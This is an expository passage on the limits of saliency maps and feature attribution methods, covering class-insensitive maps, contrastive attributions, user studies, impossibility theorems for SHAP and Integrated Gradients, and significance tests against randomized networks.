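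Researchers still use the test for new methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier designed so that its maps show how much each image patch contributes. The paper reports that the maps changed greatly when the classifier's weights were randomized layer by layer, starting with the deepest. This is a good reason to reject the idea that the maps only detect edges, but it doesn't show whether they would reveal a shortcut the classifier had learned.

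Zhang, Torres Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, are more pessimistic about saliency methods in general. They conclude from experiments across methods and measures that existing evaluations rest on unstated assumptions and do not compare saliency maps fairly or meaningfully. They also find that the maps contain too little information to explain how accurate a network is, how it responds to changes in an image, or how its classes are related.

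## Saliency maps that barely change when the class changes

A saliency method can draw a map for any class a network scores, not only the one it predicts. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows that the maps of one dog photograph for the classes "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

The husky map would have seemed fine on its own because it marks the dog. Rudin complains that researchers usually show only the map for the correct class, which hides the problem. Saliency maps tend to highlight edges, so the maps for every class could be nearly identical, even for a network that is always wrong. Someone who saw only the correct class's map would trust both the method and the network.

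### Why this class and not that one

People who ask why a network classified a dog as a husky often want to know why it didn't classify it as something else. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes the question "Why P?", which Grad-CAM addresses, from "Why P, rather than Q?", which is about the difference between two class scores, S_P − S_Q.

If a saliency method produces the same map for classes P and Q, the likelihood ratio between "this is the map for P" and "this is the map for Q" is 1. The map can't explain why the model predicted P rather than Q, because it fits both equally well.

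For plain gradients, the map of the gap is the difference between the two maps:

∂(S_P − S_Q)/∂x_i = ∂S_P/∂x_i − ∂S_Q/∂x_i

If the two maps are identical, the difference between them is zero at every pixel. Brightening a pixel slightly would change both scores by the same amount, leaving the gap between the scores unchanged. Even if both maps are accurate, we still wouldn't know why the model scored husky higher than flute.

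### How similar the maps are

Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, measured this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. For each photograph, they drew one map for the class to which VGG16 gave the highest probability and one for the class with the lowest. For one photograph, those classes were Welsh corgi and black widow spider. They computed the rank correlation between the two maps.

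For Guided Backpropagation, the correlation was close to 1 at every layer tested. This fits the proof by Nie and colleagues that in a random network the method approximately reconstructs the input image, whatever the class. Excitation backpropagation, which divides a fixed total of relevance among the units of each layer, did no better, but a contrastive version of it had the correlation closest to zero. Grad-CAM and other methods that add up signed contributions had negative correlations, so regions that scored high for the corgi tended to score low for the spider.

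Rebuffi and colleagues treat zero correlation as the ideal because a map for a class that isn't in the picture should be uninformative. But a corgi's face is good evidence against a spider, so a negative correlation may be accurate. Random noise would also give a correlation of zero.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, measured distances between maps instead. They chose two ImageNet classes at random and used VGG19 to draw a map for each class on 1,000 images. The two maps were much further apart for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, than for Guided Backpropagation. As in the randomization tests, noise may account for some of the distance between the gradient's maps. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*,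 compared seven methods on a single image and concluded that most, with the exception of Grad-CAM, were not sensitive to the class.

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, compared the saliency maps for a network's first and second choices. These are often similar things, so they are harder to separate than a corgi and a spider. They sampled 1,000 images for each network and dataset, kept the ones the network classified correctly, and measured how much the top 5% of pixels in the two maps overlapped. They used a one-sided, rank-based Wilcoxon test of the null hypothesis that the median overlap was at least 50%. A small p-value means that the maps usually shared less than half of their top pixels, and a p-value near 1 means that they usually shared more than half. The table gives the p-values for ImageNet networks. CASE is their own method, and the other five belong to the Grad-CAM family.

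| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

The five existing methods passed in 10 of the 20 method-network pairs. Grad-CAM, which had separated the most and least probable classes, passed only on DenseNet.

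The 50% threshold is lenient in one way, because two random selections of 5% of the pixels would share only about 5% of those pixels. But these methods use a coarse grid, often 7 by 7, on which the top 5% of pixels covers only two or three cells. Two maps that peak in the same cell will therefore overlap heavily even if they differ everywhere else.

The result also depends on the layer. Williamson and colleagues first used DenseNet's final convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class. When they switched to the normalization layer just before the classifier, only Score-CAM and CASE still passed. They recommend choosing layers whose few active channels are specific to a class. In the standard DenseNet-201, however, the final convolutional layer supplies only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier, so its maps may differ between classes and still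 leave out most of what determines the scores.

Rebuffi and colleagues found that Grad-CAM works poorly at every layer except the last convolutional one. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over the image, so it applies the same channel weights at every position. If a layer's channels respond to dogs and cats alike, the map will mark both animals whichever class the user selects.

### Differences that the display hides

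Whether two maps count as similar also depends on how researchers draw and compare them. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, studied Guided Backpropagation on PASCAL VOC photographs, many of which contain several kinds of object. They fine-tuned VGG16 on these photographs, drew a map for every class present in an image, and compared the maps in pairs.

They first reduced each map to two values, according to whether the method had filtered the pixel out, and counted the share of pixels on which the two maps agreed. For every pair, the share was close to 1. Then they went back to the original values and compared the averages of the two maps:

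|average 1 − average 2| / (the larger of the two)

This ranged from 0 to 0.8. At 0.8, one map's average is five times the other's.

This difference disappears in published figures because researchers rescale each map to fill the colour range. Suppose three pixels have the values 10, 5 and 0 for one class and 2, 1 and 0 for another. Dividing each map by its own maximum gives 1, 0.5 and 0 both times. Integrated Gradients has the same problem. If the husky score rises by 10 and the flute score by 2, the two maps have different totals but can still look identical after rescaling.

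Gu and Tresp conclude that Guided Backpropagation's maps contain information about the class. The averages support this only weakly. A map that is five times as strong overall shows that one score is more sensitive than the other, but not which part of the picture favours which class. Their improved method gives better evidence. It rescales both maps to the same total, subtracts one from the other and keeps the positive values, which would leave nothing if the maps differed only in overall strength.

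The improved method was tested on photographs altered imperceptibly to make the network give a wrong answer. After the alteration, the network classified a photograph of a vulture as a kite. Ordinary Guided Backpropagation maps looked the same before and after, but the area highlighted by the improved method moved from the bird's head to its wings.

A large measured difference can be misleading too. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, Deep Taylor Decomposition had larger distances between classes than Guided Backpropagation, so it seemed more sensitive to the class. When they looked at individual images, they found that in some, the maps for the two classes were almost the same, with a distance of zero. In others, the method gave a map of zeros to a class with a negative score and an ordinary map to the class with a positive score.

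The distance between a map m and a map of zeros is

‖m − 0‖ = ‖m‖

which can be large however little m depends on the class. If m has a length of 10 and a third of the images have one blank map, the average distance is about 3.3, even if the method never draws two different pictures of the same photograph. All the user learns is whether the class score was positive, which the network's output already shows.

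### When similar maps are correct

Two classes can depend on the same pixels. A husky and a malamute differ mostly in details of the face and coat, so accurate maps for the two breeds may both highlight the face. Even the flute map might be accurate. If the dog's face lowers the flute score, and the map shows only the size of each effect, the flute map will highlight the face too.

In a network with only two classes, this has to happen. Suppose a chest X-ray network gives a probability p for pneumonia and 1 − p for no pneumonia. Then

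∂(1 − p)/∂x_i = −∂p/∂x_i

and the two gradient maps are exact opposites. Drawn without signs, they are identical. A test based on overlap would fail this method, although it has made no mistake.

Similar maps therefore count against a method only when we know that the evidence for the two classes is in different places. The PASCAL VOC photographs may not meet this condition, even though their classes correspond to different objects. A network may have learned that people in its training photographs often sit on horses, and use the horse as evidence for both "horse" and "person". Yona and Greenfeld's pairs of an espresso and a baboon are safer, because only the espresso mattered for the label.

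The same difficulty arises with newer models such as CLIP and SigLIP, which score how well an image matches a written description, so a user can ask for a map of any word. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, drew maps for 4,276 ImageNet photographs with known object outlines, once with the object's name and once with the name of something absent. With CheferCAM on SigLIP, the map's overlap with the object's outline was 37.7% for the right name and 36.7% for the wrong one. LeGrad on CLIP distinguished the names better, with overlaps of 58.7% and 40.9%.

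Their explanation is geometric. These models represent each word as a vector of length 1, and related words point in similar directions. If θ is the angle between the vectors for "dog" and "cat", and the map depends linearly on the word's vector, then

map for "cat" = cos θ × (map for "dog") + a remainder

where the remainder comes from the part of "cat" that is unrelated to "dog". Across all pairs of ImageNet class names, the average cosine was 0.59 and the lowest was about 0.10. On average, then, more than half of one class's map reappears in another's.

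"Hallucinations", Bilgiç and colleagues' term for these maps, is too strong if the aim is to explain the model's score. The model computes its "cat" score from the same vector, so the dog's pixels raise that score, and an accurate map of it should mark the dog. The map is still a poor explanation of why the model scored "dog" higher than "cat".

The proposed remedy removes whatever the word's vector shares with a list of related concepts before drawing the map. When a language model wrote the list, the average overlap rose from 48.2% to 51.6% for right names and stayed at about 40% for wrong names, so most of the improvement came from better maps of objects that were present.

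### Subtracting the rival's map

An obvious way to explain why a model scored one class above another is to explain the difference between the two scores. Suppose a dog's coat adds 8 points to both the husky and malamute scores, while its blue eyes add 1 point to the husky score and subtract 1 from the malamute score. The coat dominates both saliency maps, but subtracting the malamute map from the husky map leaves 0 for the coat and 2 for the eyes.

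Gu, Yang and Tresp applied this to LRP in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018). They compute a second map and subtract it from the first to cancel what the two share. An ordinary LRP map sums to the class score if the method conserves relevance, so the difference between the maps for classes P and Q sums to S_P − S_Q.

Another way is to start from the class probability instead of the score. Networks usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p_P = exp(S_P) / Σ_j exp(S_j), and its gradient is

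∂p_P/∂x_i = p_P × [∂S_P/∂x_i − Σ_j p_j ∂S_j/∂x_i]

The sum is the average gradient over all the classes, weighted by their probabilities. The map therefore compares P with the other classes and gives most weight to the likely ones. The *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) describes this as the main value of the original paper, but notes that the paper made no large comparison with other contrastive methods.

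CASE removes what a class shares with the three classes that the network most often confuses with it. If g is the gradient for the class, taken at a late layer, and h is the average gradient for those three rivals, CASE replaces g with

g − (g·h / ‖h‖²) h

which is the part of g at right angles to h. The second choice for an image will often be one of those rivals, so CASE's low overlap follows largely from its design and doesn't show that its maps are accurate.

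Williamson and colleagues also measured how far the network's confidence fell when they removed each method's top 5% of pixels. On ResNet the average fall was 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM, a difference well within chance. On VGG, confidence fell further with LayerCAM and Score-CAM than with CASE. They point out that the pixels that distinguish a class from its rivals need not be the ones that most affect confidence. It would be more relevant to check whether removing the pixels narrows the gap between the two classes.

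A contrastive map also depends on which rival class the user chooses. A map of why the model chose "husky" rather than "flute" might highlight the whole dog, while a map of why it chose "husky" rather than "malamute" might highlight only the eyes. This is reasonable, since the law of likelihood also compares one hypothesis with another, but the rival should always be stated with the map.

### Can people use the differences?

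Even if maps differ between classes, people may not be able to use the differences. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested this in 19 studies, each with 50 people recruited online. They used photographs of birds and of ordinary ImageNet objects, and four kinds of explanation. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps. BagNet is itself a classifier that adds up evidence from small patches, so its heatmap is part of the calculation. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image to examples from the training photographs.

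In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The last column of the table is a likelihood ratio calculated from the published percentages. It is the probability that a participant accepted a prediction that was right, divided by the probability that they accepted one that was wrong.

| Explanation | Images | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Likelihood ratio |
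|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 1.08 |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 1.31 |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 1.37 |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 1.05 |
| Grad-CAM | ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 1.28 |
| BagNet | ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.02 |

For Grad-CAM on birds, if a prediction has a 50% chance of being right, learning that a participant found it convincing should raise that chance to about 52%. Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias. But they had no comparison group that saw predictions without explanations, so some participants may have been inclined to trust the model regardless of the explanations.

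The main task dealt more directly with why a model predicts one class rather than another. Participants saw four explanations of the same photograph, each for a different class, and had to pick the one for the correct class. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants couldn't rely on their own knowledge. With four options, random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

When the network had classified a bird correctly, participants picked the right explanation 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. When the network was wrong, the figure fell to 26.4% for Grad-CAM and 32.0% for BagNet. On ImageNet, the figure for Grad-CAM was 51.2% when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong.

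The 71.2% is less impressive than it looks because participants could succeed just by spotting the class the network preferred, which is also the correct class when the network is right. When another question asked them to identify the network's preferred class, they did so 69.2% of the time for correctly classified birds. Grad-CAM's maps therefore differed enough between classes to reveal the network's choice fairly often, but they hardly helped people see when that choice was wrong. An accurate map need not reveal the network's errors, so this result is stronger evidence against using the maps to catch mistakes than against their faithfulness.

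BagNet's results show that people can miss a difference between the maps. BagNet always predicts the class whose heatmap has the highest total, so participants only had to find the most strongly coloured of four heatmaps. They identified the network's choice 50.4% of the time when it had classified the bird correctly and 30.0% of the time when it hadn't.

Bilgiç and colleagues asked 200 people to say whether a heatmap was for one of two objects in the photograph or for neither. Participants were more accurate when the maps came from the corrected word vectors, so removing what the classes share can make maps easier to tell apart.

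The participants in Kim and colleagues' studies still valued explanations. On average, they said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2% more accurate before they would choose it for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk use such as self-driving cars.

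## A proof that common attribution scores can fail to beat guessing

The tests so far showed particular methods failing on particular networks, so a better method might still pass them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on a whole family of methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The theorems concern simple questions about a model's behaviour near one input, such as whether its output would go up or down if a feature increased slightly. If the class of possible models is rich enough, no rule for reading these methods' scores can guarantee better answers than guessing.

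### Completeness and linearity

An attribution method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output f(x) and its average output on some baseline inputs b:

Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − average of f(b)

where φ_j is the score of feature j. Integrated Gradients usually has a single baseline. SHAP usually has many, often a sample of the data, and computes

φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

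Here d is the number of features and S runs over every subset of the features other than j. The value v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their values from x and the rest take their values from the baselines. So SHAP measures how much the output changes when feature j switches from its baseline values to its value in x, averaged over every order in which the features could switch.

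A method is linear if the scores of a combined model f + λg are the scores of f plus λ times the scores of g. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear, and both give a score of zero to any feature the model ignores. For a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), these properties determine every score:

φ_j = f_j(x_j) − average of f_j(b_j)

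Researchers usually count completeness and linearity as reasons to choose a method. But this formula uses the value of f_j only at the input and the baselines, so the score doesn't depend on how f_j behaves just to either side of x_j.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications, and an applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would help her. Her income is 1, in some convenient unit, and the baseline is 0. The bank might be using either of two models, each made of two straight lines:

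| Income | Output of the rising model | Output of the falling model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 (applicant) | 2 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Both models give her an output of 2 and an attribution of 2 − 0 = 2, but more income would help her under one model and hurt her under the other. Any rule that uses only the attribution and the prediction must treat the two models alike.

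Suppose that on seeing this attribution, a rule answers "rising" with probability p. It then detects the rising model with probability p and raises a false alarm about the falling model with the same probability. Bilodeau and colleagues define sensitivity and specificity by the worst case, meaning the lowest probability of a correct answer for any model with the behaviour in question. The sensitivity is therefore at most p and the specificity at most 1 − p, which gives

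specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

and so sensitivity / (1 − specificity), the worst-case likelihood ratio of a "rising" answer, cannot exceed 1. Someone who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would do as well.

The general proof uses the same trick. It assumes that the two behaviours concern only a small region around x and that some baselines lie outside that region. It also assumes a class of models that can behave either way near x and still take any values elsewhere. Functions made of a few straight pieces are enough, and ReLU networks can represent these. We can then take a model with either behaviour near x and raise or lower its values further away until its attribution reaches any chosen value. If there are several features, we use a model that adds up a separate function f_j of each feature j. Changing f_j doesn't change the other features' scores, so we can adjust the scores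 one at a time until the two models match on all of them.

The slope is one example of a local behaviour. The result also covers algorithmic recourse (finding which change would get someone a better decision) and the search for spurious features (checking whether the model responds to something it should ignore).

The theorem shows what can go wrong for methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) incorrectly describes it as proving that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

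### The worst case and the average

The worst case is a harsh standard. An applicant who always reads a positive attribution as "rising" will be wrong about the falling model every time, so her rule has a worst-case specificity of 0, and this would be true even if she were right about every other model.

The likelihood ratios in earlier sections average over the models that fit each hypothesis. An average ratio can be far above 1 even when the worst-case ratio is not, so the theorem doesn't determine how much evidence a typical attribution provides, which depends on how common each model is.

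A family of simple models shows how far the average can vary. Let

f(x) = ax² − x

with a drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. The user wants to know whether the model is rising or falling at x = 1, where its slope is 2a − 1. It is rising if a is above 0.5, which happens for about 31% of the models.

Suppose the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal chance. The average output over the baselines is 0.64a, because the −x terms cancel, and the attribution is

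(a − 1) − 0.64a = 0.36a − 1

This is negative unless a is above about 2.78. The attribution is therefore negative for 99.1% of the rising models and 100% of the falling ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.01 in favour of falling. A user who takes a negative attribution to mean that the model is falling will be wrong about nearly every rising model.

Bilodeau and colleagues also include an average-case result of this kind. Its proof assumes that the baselines average zero, although the proposition doesn't list this as a condition. The choice of baseline matters a great deal, as the same family of models shows:

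| Baseline | Attribution | Negative for rising models | Negative for falling models | Likelihood ratio of a negative score | Models whose slope and score have opposite signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 or 0.8, equal chance | 0.36a − 1 | 99.1% | 100% | 1.01 | 30.6% |
| Always −0.8 | 0.36a − 1.8 | Over 99.99% | 100% | 1.00 | 30.9% |
| Always 0 | a − 1 | 48.6% | 100% | 2.1 | 15.0% |
| Always 0.8 | 0.36a − 0.2 | 6.2% | 100% | 16 | 1.9% |

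When the baseline is fixed at 0.8, a negative score is as good evidence as erasing the tag was in the invented X-ray example. The method is complete and linear in every row, and the models are the same. So although Sarpong and Commey's account of the theorem is wrong, their main recommendation, that researchers should report the baseline and other choices behind an attribution, seems right.

We can see why the baseline matters by splitting the attribution for a single baseline b into two parts:

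f(1) − f(b) = (2a − 1)(1 − b) − a(1 − b)²

The first part is the slope times the distance to the baseline, and the second comes from the model's curvature. At b = 0.8 their multipliers are 0.2 and 0.04, so the slope dominates. At b = −0.8 they are 1.8 and 3.24, and the curvature largely hides the slope.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, proved a general version of this. They consider any method that is complete for a fixed baseline, is linear, gives zero to unused features and doesn't react too sharply to small changes in the model. Its attribution must equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder of size at most

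L × d × M / 2

where M is the model's greatest curvature, d is the number of features and L measures how strongly the attribution reacts to changes in the model. If the model is linear, M is 0 and the attribution gives the slope exactly. The bound says less about image classifiers, because d is the number of pixel values and may be in the hundreds of thousands.

The user in the quadratic example could also do better by using the score's value as well as its sign. With the baseline at −0.8 or 0.8, a score of s means that a = (s + 1) / 0.36, so the model is rising whenever the score is above −0.82. A user who knew this would never be wrong. The theorem doesn't apply here because no two models in this family have the same attribution but different slopes. If the family also had a cubic term, cx³, the attribution would be 0.36a − 1 + c and the slope 2a − 1 + 3c, so models with the same attribution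 could have different slopes.

### What happened with trained networks

Experiments are needed to show which models are common. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on tabular data and on images, and tried to infer the networks' behaviour from their attributions. They reported the results as ROC curves, which plot a test's sensitivity against its false alarm rate as the threshold for a positive answer changes. Guessing gives a diagonal line. The slope of a line from the origin to any point on the curve is the likelihood ratio of a positive answer, so a curve that stays close to the diagonal has ratios close to 1 everywhere.

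On the tabular data, methods that use only the model's behaviour close to the input did better than methods that compare the input with distant baselines, as the theory suggests. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

The image result is less damaging to saliency maps than it sounds, because the tests changed one pixel at a time, and a single pixel among thousands rarely matters much to a classifier. People usually use saliency maps to learn about a region, such as the lungs, and a method could fail on single pixels but still point to the right region. The paper also gives only the curves, without the underlying numbers, so we can't calculate the likelihood ratios. Still, the experiments used ordinary trained networks, so they are better evidence about typical models than the theorem is.

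### Gradients and direct queries

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. For a small enough change in a feature it works well, for the reason that makes it a gradient. If ε is the size of the change, then

f(x + ε) − f(x) = f′(x) ε + remainder

and the remainder is at most Kε²/2, where K is the greatest curvature between the two points. The gradient therefore has the right sign whenever ε is below 2|f′(x)| / K. In the quadratic family, a user who relies on the gradient to predict the effect of raising x from 1 to 1.1 will get the direction wrong for about 0.8% of models. For a change from 1 to 2, this rises to about 6%.

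The guarantee holds only if the curvature is limited. The function kx² has a gradient of 0 at x = 0 whatever k is, but moving from there by ε changes the output by kε². If k is large enough in magnitude, even a tiny step can raise or lower the output by a huge amount, depending on k's sign. So where a smooth model's gradient isn't zero, it is reliable for small enough steps, but no single step size is small enough for every model.

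A user who can run the model can more simply make the change and see what happens. One extra query answers the applicant's question, because at an income of 1.05 the rising model gives 2.25 and the falling one gives 1.75. Running a model on an X-ray with the hospital's tag erased is the same kind of query. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once researchers state precisely what they want to know, repeated evaluations of the model can outperform many of the more complicated attribution methods.

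Attribution also takes too much computing time to be a quick substitute for queries. Integrated Gradients needs the gradient at many points between the baseline and the input. With 20 features, the SHAP formula for each score covers every subset of the other 19, about half a million in all, so in practice software has to estimate the score from a sample of subsets. A user with a definite question could use the same computing time to answer it with queries.

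Queries also have limits when the user has to search for a change that would reverse the bank's decision. Suppose 1% of the possible changes would reverse it. Then 300 random queries will find one about 95% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But if the decision reverses only when each of five features lands in a particular tenth of its range, only 1 change in 100,000 works, and a 95% chance of finding one takes about 300,000 queries. An attribution might help the user decide where to look first, and the user could then test those changes directly. An attribution may also be all that a rejected applicant receives, since banks don't usually let customers run the model.

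Researchers can also use queries to grade attributions. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) calculates the share of test inputs on which changing the top-scored feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom-scored one. A random ranking should score about half, so a method has to score higher than that to beat guessing. Another of its checks compares models from a Rashomon set, a group of models that perform about equally well. If the attributions for two models name different top features, each model should be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. This check is more interesting because a method that ignored the models and always named the same feature would never produce such a disagreement.

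### What a user has to know beforehand

The theorem relies on a rich class of models, so a user who can rule out most of that class may learn something from an attribution. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, worked out which assumptions are enough for tabular data. They start with the set of models that the user thinks possible. Seeing the prediction for one input narrows this set to the models that make the same prediction, and seeing the explanation narrows it to those that would also get the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if there is a positive probability that it rules out some previously possible combination of outputs on a random sample of inputs.

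This is a low bar, because excluding some behaviour in a tiny neighbourhood of the input is enough. Many explanations still fail to clear it:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even one with a limit on its slope | A function with limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |

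The proofs resemble the argument about the loan models. Given any explanation and any finite set of other inputs, a flexible enough model can match the explanation by changing its outputs only on inputs outside that set. For the same reason, a thousand SHAP explanations are no more help than one if the tree could have any depth.

SHAP can fail even on a model that seems ideal for it. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, SHAP recovers each function's contribution at the input exactly. But if each function is a tree of unlimited depth, its value could be completely different at a very close input, so the user learns nothing about how the model behaves at other inputs.

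The positive results also have limits. The SHAP result relies on a tree of depth K having at most 2^K different outputs, and the proof gives a restriction only when the sample has enough points to cover all of those outputs. For a tree of depth 10, that can take about a thousand points, which is far from showing an applicant what a higher income would do. The gradient result excludes ordinary ReLU networks, because their slope changes abruptly where one straight piece meets the next. Günther and colleagues show that it is enough for the gradient to be stable around the particular input, but someone still has to establish that stability.

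When the curvature has a known limit, a user can infer from the gradient how the model behaves near the input. If the slope is 0.6 at the input and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, it stays positive for a distance of at least 0.3. The user needs both numbers, but explanations normally include only the slope.

Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations at every input only if it is already simple. Ulrike von Luxburg, one of the paper's authors, had argued something similar in a 2023 workshop talk. Jessica Hullman described the talk on a statistics blog and compared the situation with clustering, where researchers could prove that their algorithms worked only if they made assumptions so strong that anyone could see the clusters by looking at the data.

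That may be too pessimistic, because this definition counts an explanation as informative only if it rules out some behaviour that was possible before. The explanation must have a likelihood of exactly zero under that behaviour, so one that only made a behaviour a million times less probable would count as uninformative. Günther and colleagues prove, for example, that gradients are uninformative for straight lines with tiny wiggles added, since a wiggle can be too small to notice and still steep enough to give the gradient any value. If training rarely produced such steep wiggles, a gradient would still be strong evidence about the line. Günther and colleagues leave arguments from high probability to future work, though these are what a researcher with a trained network most needs. Such arguments require a prior over the models that training tends to produce, which nobody has derived from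 theory.

### Other questions, other limits

Even when an attribution describes the model correctly, it may not answer the user's question. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews results on suppressor variables, which show how this happens. Suppose one sensor measures a signal plus some noise, and a second sensor measures only the noise. The best model of the signal subtracts the second reading from the first. The second sensor is unrelated to the signal, but the paper points out that Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and LIME all give it a nonzero score. Because this model is linear, its attributions fully describe its slopes. They are accurate about the model, which does use the second sensor, and mislead only someone who takes a high score to mean that a feature is related to the prediction target.

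*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns closely correlated features. In its example, a lender retrains a model 20 times with different random seeds, and SHAP ranks income as the main driver about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio the other half. The paper proves, with a version in the proof checker Lean, that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete. It recommends averaging the scores over many retrained models. Averaging makes sense for someone studying which features models trained on such data generally use. But a rejected applicant needs to know about the model that rejected her, and the average could hide a real difference between that model and the rest.

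Researchers can also get a guaranteed answer to one question from SHAP, if they change how they use it. They often average the size of a feature's SHAP values over their data and discard the features with low averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example where this goes wrong. The data points lie on a ring, and the model's output there clearly depends on both coordinates, but the SHAP value of the first coordinate is zero at every point. This can happen because SHAP mixes feature values from different data points, which produces inputs off the ring, and the model's outputs on those inputs can cancel the first coordinate's effect.

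The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table separately before computing the SHAP values, so that the average also covers those unusual combinations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature's SHAP values are zero throughout this larger set of inputs exactly when the model's output there doesn't depend on the feature. A small average guarantees that removing the feature would have little effect. This guarantee extends to KernelSHAP, the most popular way of estimating SHAP values, even when its estimates are poor.

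This is compatible with the negative result about a thousand explanations. A finite number of SHAP explanations can't determine how an arbitrary tree behaves at other particular inputs. It is much easier to determine whether a feature matters on average over a whole distribution, and a random sample is a good way to do that.

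## Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits compared with randomized networks

To persuade other neuroscientists to correct for multiple comparisons, Craig Bennett, Michael Miller and George Wolford showed that a dead salmon's brain could seem to respond to emotions in photographs. The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. If an analysis tests 10,000 places in the brain, each needs a p-value below 0.000005 instead of 0.05. Corrections of this kind remove the salmon's apparent response.

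The demonstration was convincing because everyone knew that a dead fish does not judge emotions, so any analysis showing that it does must be a false positive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests a network with random weights as the equivalent for interpretability, since it has the same architecture as a trained network but has learned nothing. The paper gives a small example with BERT, the language model used in the earlier experiments on film reviews. After all of BERT's weights were randomized, some directions in its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

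Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove those correlations, as it did for the salmon. It doesn't help when trained and randomized networks both score far above chance, because those scores aren't due to luck.

### A test against randomized networks

The paper turns the comparison into a significance test. The researcher first runs an interpretability method on the trained network and records a score, T_obs. For a probe, this could be its accuracy on new sentences. For a circuit, it could be how well the circuit reproduces the network's outputs, and for an attribution method, how well its scores match the effects of real interventions. The researcher then makes B randomized networks and repeats the whole method on each, which gives the scores T₁ to T_B. The p-value is

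p = (1 + number of randomized networks with T_b ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 randomized networks scores as high as the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one of them does, p is 2/21, or about 0.095. Both the numerator and the denominator include the trained network itself. If training made no difference, the trained network would be like one more random draw, so its score would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 21. The chance of a p-value at or below 0.05 would therefore be at most 5%, however few randomized networks the researcher used.

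Researchers can randomize a network in several ways, each of which tests a different rival hypothesis. They can replace all the weights with random values, replace all except the word embeddings (the vectors a language model looks up for each word before its first layer), or replace a single layer. They can also use a copy of the network from early in training. Several of these methods take little computing time, and none requires training a language model again.

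The paper states that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain if the randomization covers all the weights. That is slightly too strong, because up to 5% of the tests will still give a false alarm at the usual threshold of 0.05. Testing every layer also brings back the salmon study's problem of multiple comparisons. BERT's standard version has 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to about 0.0042. With 100 randomized networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099, so no layer could pass. The researcher would need at least 239 randomized networks for any layer to reach the corrected threshold.

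### Sentiment, grammar and geography

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three kinds of probe, each time with 100 randomized networks.

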